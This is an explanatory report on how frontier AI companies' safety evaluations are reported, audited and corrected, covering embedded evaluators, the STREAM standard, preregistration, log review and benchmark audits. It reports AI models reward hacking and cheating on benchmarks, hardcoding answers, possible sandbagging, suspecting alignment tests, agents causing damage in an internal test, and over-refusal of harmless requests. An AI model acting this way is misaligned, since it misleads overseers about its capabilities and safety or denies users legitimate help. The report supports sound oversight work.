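After the Hugging Face attack, both companies promised outsiders much more. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

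More than 200 researchers signed a letter setting out evaluators' minimum conditions, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation. The companies had made promises, but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

Both companies disputed this at least partly. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

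### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. The evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in their letter. If Faculty counts as a new firm, its reports may also need Anthropic's approval.

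In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed this. But Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His objection is about how much six people can review, so it would apply even if METR could publish whatever it wanted.

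In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. So unwelcome findings about Anthropic can at least reach the public.

### OpenAI's four pilots

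On 16 November, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal, as the evaluators' announcements and the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
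| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

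The pilots fall short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people for four months.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

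OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

The publication terms are better than those of 2025. Transluce has editorial control of its report and takes no payment from OpenAI. It will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said.

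But neither can publish everything it finds. Transluce's most serious restriction is probably the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because some risks arise before release. The Hugging Face agents, for example, did their damage during an internal test. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

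### The case for confidentiality review

Companies have good reasons to review a report before it comes out. They can correct factual errors, and METR itself considers such reviews very reasonable because developers can share technical details only with outsiders who keep them private. Without a review, evaluators would probably get less access, and their reports would be freer but less well informed.

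Some findings, such as a description of a working jailbreak, would help attackers if published before the company had fixed the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Software security researchers commonly give companies the same kind of notice. The delay should have an end date, or a company could prevent publication by never fixing the problem.

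Companies also worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets without affecting the report. The first is harder to justify, because an employee is unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague is in the room.

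Confidential information and evidence about risk often overlap. In 2025, Anthropic told METR how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. Competitors would want this information, but it also helps show whether a new model is similar enough to the old one for earlier safety evidence to apply. Removing it from what is published protects a trade secret but weakens the public argument about risk.

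A narrow review can deal with much of this. The company would identify specific secrets and give comments, and the evaluator would decide everything else, including tone, and mark every cut. Someone must still settle disputes over whether something is really secret. In Transluce's pilot, disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so nobody outside the organisation can overrule a redaction.

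## What do reporting standards ask for, and do developers meet them?

A reporting standard lists what a report should contain, so readers can check a report for gaps even without access to the model. Researchers, government institutes and companies published several voluntary standards and guides for AI evaluations between August 2025 and November 2026.

The most detailed reporting standard is probably STREAM, which has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They first consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society.

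| Group | What the developer should report | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, which scores would be reassuring or worrying, and a sample question | 3 |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how reliably | 9 |
| Elicitation | The model version, its safeguards, and how testers drew out its best performance | 3 |
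| Model performance | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | 3 |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison | 5 |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely progress, time for review, and disagreements | 5 |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. If people grade the answers, for instance, the three criteria on automatic grading don't apply. Each criterion is scored as one point, half a point or zero, and only information in the report itself counts. A developer that leaves out the human experts' scores, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gets no credit for them even if the benchmark's designers published them elsewhere.

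### What STREAM asks about disappointing and broken tests

Under several criteria, the developer should state which scores would be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability and which would suggest that it has one. For full credit, it must also say whether it chose these ranges before or after running the test. In an invented example, science undergraduates average 60 per cent on a multiple-choice laboratory test. The developer decides in advance that a lower score would rule out expert-level skill in its model, while a higher score would only mean that the model needs more testing.

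The developer should also report a confidence interval, the number of times it ran the test, and the results under any other conditions that matter for safety, such as different tools or safeguards. If it tried no other conditions, it has to say so. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with another set of invented results.

| Setup | Average score (95% interval) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% (42.1 to 52.5) | 68.8% |
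| Extra supporting software | 52.6% (47.9 to 57.3) | 71.2% |
| Extra software, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9 to 68.5) | 81.9% |

The 60 per cent threshold comes from a separate example, but suppose it applied to these results. The average in the first row would rule out the danger, because its whole interval is below 60, but the average in the last row would not. A developer that published only the first row would report a true score but falsely reassure readers. Even in the standard setup, the best run scored above 60, so the threshold means little unless the developer says whether it applies to the average or the best run.

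A criterion on safeguards covers refusals. The developer should explain which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them. If refusals affected the result, the developer should also disclose how much, for example by giving the number of questions the model refused. A reader could use that number to work out the range of possible scores.

Under STREAM, developers that run only part of a test should give the full number of questions and explain how they chose that part. OpenAI's disclosure about the 23 coding problems that would not run on its systems would meet this criterion. But STREAM has no criterion specifically for crashed runs or for passes that a model got by cheating.

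Under interpretation, the developer has to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. In the example given, a company would have raised its risk rating if at least three of five conditions had held. One condition was that the model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another was that it improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The company had sent the list of conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing. The list combines several kinds of evidence, including the votes of an expert panel, so it is a good answer to developers who object that no single score can settle the matter.

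The developer should also describe any notable disagreement about the result. In the invented case, three of eight members of a safety team object to the risk rating, each for a different reason. A panel of outside experts backs the rating two to one, and the company keeps it but agrees to retest the model sooner. A reader would learn much more from this account than from the rating alone.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

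Reed and colleagues graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people graded most of the tests separately, then all three researchers settled the differences. They invited the companies to comment before publication. The three researchers had all helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people might grade some criteria differently.

They first took the best result for each criterion across the three reports. At least one test met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, including eight in full, and no report met the other seven. Because the figure of 16 combines results from all three reports, it does not describe any single one.

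Individual tests did worse. In the o3 report, a test on laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, but a set of long-form questions about biological risk met only 8 of 22. No test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

Some reporting gaps would have been easy to close. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human experts' scores. Each company could have improved its report by copying the others.

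The seven criteria that no developer met included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation, and stating concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. The lack of sample questions is surprising because OpenAI had published partly blacked-out questions about biological threats in 2024. Anthropic came closest to stating conditions that would have changed its conclusion, by giving thresholds for individual tests.

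The three companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades don't show that they ignored it. The grades are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed. But some of the same gaps remain in 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test, and it describes the Critical threshold for hacking without giving the corresponding test scores. STREAM doesn't formally cover hallucination or hacking, though McCaslin and colleagues expected it to be fairly easy to extend.

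### Guidance from governments

The American draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, comes from CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Comments closed in March 2026. There was apparently still no final version that July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science linked to the initial public draft in its own guidance.

The network builds on NIST's draft but writes more narrowly, for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of AI agents, though it thinks much of its advice applies to agent tests. Many of the hardest cases, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore fall outside its formal scope.

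The network's most useful advice is to divide the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for choosing prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 per cent for the reported score. Testers shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished choosing.

This removes the advantage of picking a lucky result, but it makes the score less precise. On a test of 200 questions, the final set might contain 45. If the model's true score is 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 points on 45 questions, compared with 7 on all 200. The network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a very large test doesn't need so many questions for tuning.

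The network also wants testers to record which settings they tried and discarded, what problems they found, and what they did about them, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. But it mostly asks testers to document these things, without saying that they must publish them. It is clearer about signs that a model has recognised a test. If the model's output mentions being tested, testers should report that beside the result.

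*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a more general guide, which Canada contributed to a series of posts by members of the AAIMES Network. It lists the minimum that any evaluator should report: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also disclose possible sources of error. For example, an AI grader that counts refusals may misclassify some answers, so the report should explain how far people checked its work. The post has no specific rule on invalid runs.

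### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026. It lists five hazards that can make a score misleading:

- reward hacking, where the model gets credit through a shortcut
- refusals
- contamination, where the model has seen the answers or can look them up
- broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or unreliable tools
- sandbagging, where the model does badly on purpose

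For each test, OpenAI wants evaluators to explain how they looked for such problems and how confirmed cases affected the score. If a model refused some tasks, the report should give the number of refusals. If testers disqualified apparent successes, the report should show which ones, why, and "how much the result depends on that judgment". None of the other documents asks as clearly for invalid runs to be reported.

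OpenAI also asks evaluators to treat some scores as lower bounds. In one of AISI's hacking tests, performance improved by up to 59 per cent when testers raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, and it was still rising at the higher limit. A report that presented the score as the model's maximum would be wrong.

OpenAI's own reports would have been better had they followed this advice. The GPT-5.6 system card, published less than six weeks after the playbook, left out METR's three estimates, which showed how much the result depended on the treatment of cheating. The playbook also recommends comparing models on a shared setup, or a fixed set of standard ones, and clearly labelling comparisons in which each model has its own optimised setup. In September, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 beside its rivals' scores from a different harness, and a footnote explained only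 part of the difference.

Anthropic published recommendations for safety tests on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends that developers decide what they want to measure before testing, check AI graders against human experts, report uncertainty, and record the settings so that others can repeat the test.

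Anthropic is especially critical of refusal rates. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counted refusals, while failing people who needed help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful ones. Having both rates would help readers interpret results like those of Mythos 5, which refused fewer malicious coding requests but helped with more legitimate security work.

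| Source | Invalid runs | Abandoned tests |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Publish the effect of refusals and the choice of questions; no specific rule on crashes or cheating | No rule |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Record problems and fixes; publish signs that the model recognised the test | Record discarded settings |
| AAIMES Network | Publish possible sources of error | No rule |
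| OpenAI | Publish refusals, disqualified successes and their effect on the score | No rule |
| Anthropic, as Ryan describes it | Publish uncertainty and test settings | None mentioned |

Disclosing an invalid run can take very little space. In the list of changes to its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) explains that it lowered a score on Humanity's Last Exam from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent after better detection software found three more cases of cheating. Readers learn even from this small correction that Anthropic kept checking after publication and how it treated what it found.

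### Collecting what is already public

Standards of this kind depend on busy people filling in forms. Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation schemes rarely caught on, and they built Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, to avoid this problem. Their software collects published results, benchmark descriptions and model details, matches different names for the same thing, and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

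The cards also show what a headline score refers to. For example, GPT-5 is reported to score 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. According to its card, this is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of those tests, as presented by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only "MATH" could easily compare the score with one on different questions.

Reuel and colleagues found that nearly all results lacked a basic setting and that few had a second source. They also measured how well people document the benchmarks themselves. For the median benchmark, they found only 10.7 per cent of the information they looked for. They looked for a lot of information, and their software may have missed some of it, so the exact figure matters less than how low it is.

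Evaluation Cards can reveal gaps in published results but not the existence of unpublished ones. Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded pilot runs, commitments made before a test and changes made during it, because these are seldom documented publicly. They leave those to preregistration.

### Can disclosure do harm?

Publishing more about a test can help people who want to cause harm. A sample answer might include instructions for making a virus more dangerous, and attackers can learn what to try from a description of a jailbreak. Published questions can also end up in the next model's training data.

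The AAIMES Network post deals with this by dividing disclosure into three tiers. The public gets enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the model. The post also recommends holding back a large share of the test questions, since a company could use published ones to generate similar training data.

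McCaslin and colleagues let developers black out sensitive passages without losing credit if an independent body has seen the hidden material and confirms this in the report. Their sample question asks for a way to enhance a pathogen, and it still shows readers how difficult the task is even though the pathogen and the enhanced characteristic are blacked out. Readers can rely on the confirmation only to the extent that the independent body is free to say that the hidden material doesn't support the developer's claim.

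Most information about a failed test isn't dangerous. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of crashed runs, the number of refusals or the width of a confidence interval. But refusal counts for each topic could show where the safeguards are weakest, so a developer might reasonably publish only the total.

Publishing thresholds could also let a model learn from its training data which score would bring restrictions, then aim below it. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52 per cent of these cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. A developer worried about this risk could give its thresholds to a government institute before testing, as in the STREAM example, and keep them out of the public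 report.

### Filling in the form without being candid

McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it hard for developers to give empty answers. They asked specific questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, in place of vague ones about how a developer built a test. Five people then tried a late draft on two real reports, and their comments led to clearer wording.

Specific questions work well for facts such as a grader's qualifications, but less well for the criteria on failure. A developer gets full credit on disagreements if it reports that there were none and explains how it would have handled them. STREAM's template includes a sentence in which the developer chooses between "some" and "no" notable disagreements, and an outsider can't check the choice.

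The criterion on changing the conclusion has a similar weakness. To get full credit, a developer must say whether it registered the conditions in advance, but it need not have registered them. It could look at the results, choose conditions that the model doesn't meet, and truthfully say that it hadn't registered them in advance. A careful reader would give such conditions little weight, but the developer would get the same grade as if it had registered them.

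Other requirements, including the one on refusals, apply only where relevant. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't notice if a developer ignores these requirements, so the omission may not lower the developer's grade. A developer therefore gains little by counting and publishing its refusals.

In medicine, researchers introduced CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, in 1996. In trials published ten years later that had no significant main result, Boutron and her colleagues still found spin in 68 per cent of abstracts. Not all of the trials' authors would have used the checklist, and reporting might have been worse without it. But a paper can include every fact a checklist requires and still mislead readers by emphasising the wrong result.

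### Are the most open companies punished?

Critics can only assess what a company publishes. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available and didn't grade companies that had published too little for a useful comparison. Stein-Perlman's critique covered the same three companies. Simula found regressions in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 partly because Anthropic had reported them. All three critiques would have missed a company that released a model with no safety report.

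Companies therefore have some reason to fear being candid, though none of this shows that criticism has led any of them to publish less. Anthropic's September 2026 summary contained more bad news than its June summary, which Simula had criticised.

Part of the problem comes from how critics choose which companies to grade, and they could correct it. STREAM gives no points for missing information, so a company with no report would come last if graders included it. Reed and colleagues sensibly left such companies out because they wanted to find good practices that others could copy. But a public ranking that did the same would let companies avoid a low score by publishing nothing.

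Individual failures are harder to grade fairly. If one developer reports ten cheated runs and another reports none, the second looks better, although it may not have checked. OpenAI's request that evaluators explain how they looked for each hazard would help, because graders could then distinguish a developer that read every log and found none from one that doesn't say whether it looked. They could give credit for the search, regardless of what it found.

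### What a checklist cannot catch

An honest and complete STREAM report can still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that they grade only the reporting, and that nobody should use the grade to judge whether a model is safe. For example, a developer could fully explain how it chose a threshold that is far too lenient, though readers would at least have the information they need to object.

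A checklist also doesn't capture where information appears. Anthropic reported in the body of its card, but not in the summary, that the browser attacks succeeded more often against Mythos 5 than against earlier models. Someone checking only whether the card contained this result would have marked it as present. Checklists don't cover launch posts, which far more people read.

The most serious gap concerns tests left out of the report. Suppose a company starts five tests of biological risk. Two give alarming results in the first few runs, and the staff stop them because they decide, perhaps rightly, that the questions are badly written. The company then publishes the other three in full, with intervals, baselines and sample questions, and could get full marks on each. STREAM does ask for other important evidence behind the conclusion, but the company decides which evidence is important.

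Leaving out a test can improve the grade even though readers learn less. The two tests from the o3 report together met 19 of 42 applicable criteria, or 45 per cent. Without the long-form questions, the figure would have been 55 per cent.

Companies also stop tests for good reasons. According to Ryan, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, after incidents in which its models caused trouble. A reader of a system card from that period would need to know which tests were missing, and one line for each would be enough. But an outsider can't tell that a line was left out without a list of the tests the company had planned to run.

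## Which checks make it harder to hide an unfavourable result?

### Preregistration

Preregistration can show readers which tests a company planned. The tester has to leave a dated copy of the plan somewhere nobody can alter it before running the test. Anyone can then compare the plan with the report and see any selective reporting.

For an AI evaluation, the plan would need to specify at least four things. The examples come from an invented test of whether a model can break into computer systems.

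| What the tester fixes | Example | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of 100 tasks solved at least once | Leading with whichever score looks best |
| Number of attempts | Ten per task, with a named harness and token limit | Reporting one attempt because the result over ten is alarming |
| Rule for invalid runs | Rerun every crash, count cheated passes as successes, report refusals separately | Picking the rule that gives the lowest score |
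| Meaning of each outcome | Under 20%: no change. 20 to 40%: more tests. Over 40%: stronger safeguards | Explaining away an awkward score |

The plan should also list the company's other intended tests, so that an abandoned one leaves a gap.

The evidence that registration works comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, all of which were registered before publication, only two (8 per cent) did.

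Twelve of the 25 registered trials had a significant positive result on some other heart-related measure. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers might have reported that result first. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 per cent.

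The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall, because anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin rule out one explanation, that later trials compared drugs with stronger treatments, since about 60 per cent used a placebo in both periods. But they mention that approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them partway through. Registering late would still stop researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, provided they hadn't looked at the data before they registered.

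Registration also doesn't stop researchers from ignoring their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of them, the outcomes in the paper didn't match the plan. Researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

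Many of these discrepancies were probably minor, and only 13 trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether. But the discrepancies were easy to avoid, because the project counted any openly declared change as correct reporting.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and JAMA rejected every letter, although all five journals had endorsed the CONSORT checklist. So a plan is useful only if somebody compares it with the report and can publish what they find. The comparison took between one and seven hours per trial, which is little work compared with running a trial.

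AI companies can cheat on preregistration more easily than medical researchers can. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so it's hard to run one secretly before registering it. An AI company could run a test overnight, look at the score and register its plan the next morning. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in its time-horizon evaluations would take about a day if nothing broke. Preregistration is therefore more convincing when it comes from outside evaluators who commit to a plan before they get access to the model, as the international network of government bodies recommends.

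Public examples in AI seem to be rare, which is why Evaluation Cards don't cover them. METR does some of what is needed. It already had a standard rule for runs in which the model cheated when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers know that it didn't choose the 11.3-hour figure after seeing the alternatives. METR also names some recent models for which it has no estimate, which in spring 2026 included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its policy is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. This is sensible, but METR still decides which estimates qualify.

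### Reading the logs

Someone has to read the logs to find out how the model got its score, because a plan can't show this. The developer can publish the logs or open them to selected outsiders. Reading them can expose a high score that the model got by cheating, or a reassuringly low one caused by refusals and broken software.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. They used language models to search some of the logs for particular kinds of behaviour. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the correct answers online in eight cases instead of working them out. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the automatic checks.

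The logs also contained harmful mistakes that the scores did not reflect; some agents, for example, booked flights with the wrong credit card. A typical web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card details, so a company could truthfully report the same score for a cautious product and a dangerous one.

One fault was in the official software for TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark. It came with a ready-made agent whose worked examples included real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw out the results.

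Kirgis and colleagues later reviewed the same airline benchmark and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. The main measure was the share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average across 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

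The average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent because removing the faulty tasks halved the test from 50 tasks to 25. The models had solved almost none of the faulty tasks, so the average number solved barely changed, from 10.4 to 10. The search also started with tasks that almost every model had failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. Even so, half of the test was measuring something other than the models' ability, and other researchers had independently found many of the same faults.

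In the same review, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same reliability score. But on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The headline score didn't show this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

Log review takes a lot of work because there are many logs to read, and a single one can run to a million tokens. Testers therefore use AI models for most of the reading, but those models also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing the original task, and that testers often learn more from reading a few logs closely than from extra runs. This is convincing for obvious behaviour, such as opening an answer key, but less so when a model hides what it is doing.

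The counts are also likely to be too low. Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked a sample of the logs that their software had flagged, which shows how many flags were false alarms but not how many cases the software missed.

Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. A company has more reason to hesitate to publish its logs, which may contain trade secrets, private data or unpublished test questions. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. This access helps readers only if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

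### Running the test again

An independent rerun tests whether a score depends on the developer's setup, a lucky run or a model customers can't get. One rerun showed that Llama 4 Maverick's second place on Chatbot Arena didn't apply to the version people could download. Another left Meta's reassuring conclusion about hacking unsupported.

Sometimes an outsider can refute a score without repeating the test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer known as Xeophon discovered that the test environment contained each project's complete history, including later fixes, and that the model had looked up the solutions. By then, the result had attracted a lot of attention.

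A second score that differs from the first doesn't always mean that the first was wrong. When Epoch AI compared popular software for running a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on the settings. The Decoder also reports that the Chinese company MiniMax found a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between using its own connection to its model and using a standard one.

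The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. Kapoor and colleagues spent $13 on average to run one model on a scientific benchmark, and more than $450 on a web-browsing one. They didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing one because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Setting up a benchmark could take a person a week before they built shared software for it.

Even with enough money, an outsider may not be testing the same system. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without announcing it. A change to OpenAI's interface also broke several of the agents they were testing. Without the developer's cooperation, outsiders can't rerun a test that uses an unreleased model or private questions, which rules out many dangerous-capability tests.

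### Correcting the record

If an error gets past all these checks, the publisher can still correct it openly. In 2026, OpenAI reported serious faults in two coding benchmarks, and METR fixed an error in its time-horizon calculations.

| What was wrong | Who found it | How long it stood | What happened to earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which had created this version | 18 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores but gave no revised ones |
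| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, which had recommended it | At least eight months | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation but gave no revised scores |
| METR's time horizons | METR doesn't say | Unknown, but 11 days for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR corrected the estimates and logged the change |

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), mostly automatic checks that rejected correct solutions.

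If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9, leaving almost no room to measure progress. OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory, so they must have seen that material in training.

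Revising the old scores would have been difficult because the faulty checks had lowered them and the memorised solutions had raised them, by different amounts for each model. But OpenAI could have added a warning to its older launch posts, and it doesn't mention doing so.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and its human engineers found 249. The best models had by then reached 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

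These errors also matter for safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described software engineering as a key part of how the company judged whether a model had reached Medium risk for acting autonomously. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable, and therefore less risky. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, but it doesn't say in either audit whether it rechecked any earlier risk decisions.

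METR estimates time horizons by fitting curves, and a setting in its software mistakenly penalised steep ones, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50 per cent success line at a longer task, so their horizons came out too long. In a post about the mistake, METR (2026) says that fixing it on 3 March cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

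METR recorded the correction in the public update log on its results page and again in a progress report (METR, 2026). The post about the error omits who found it and when it first entered the software. Those details would have helped readers judge how well METR's internal checks work.

METR then looked for other weaknesses and published those too. In one experiment, it counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can find online cut the estimate to just over seven hours. METR reports that most reasonable changes to the method lower the estimates for recent models, though the new estimates usually stay within the wide margins of error it had already published.

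This is better than a correction alone, because readers also learn how much confidence to place in the new number. It shows that an organisation can admit an error without abandoning the measure.

Epoch AI has issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems. Scores on the old version can't be compared directly with scores on the new one, so a company that puts both on the same chart could make a change in the questions look like progress in the models. The company should either rerun the older models on the corrected version or label each score with the version used.

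Thorough corrections take a lot of work. OpenAI's first audit had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems, for a total of more than 800 reviews. The company also chose those problems because its model kept failing them, so the audit was unlikely to find checks that were too easy to pass. The second audit did look for such checks. Kirgis and colleagues propose a public register of known faults for each benchmark, which would at least save others from rediscovering them.

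### Letting someone else write the summary

It would take much less work to have someone with no stake in the release write the summary or challenge the company's draft. This could stop a company from reporting its worst results only in the body of a long report, though it wouldn't catch a broken test. A typical system card takes about two hours to read, so a careful reviewer could probably do the job in a few days.

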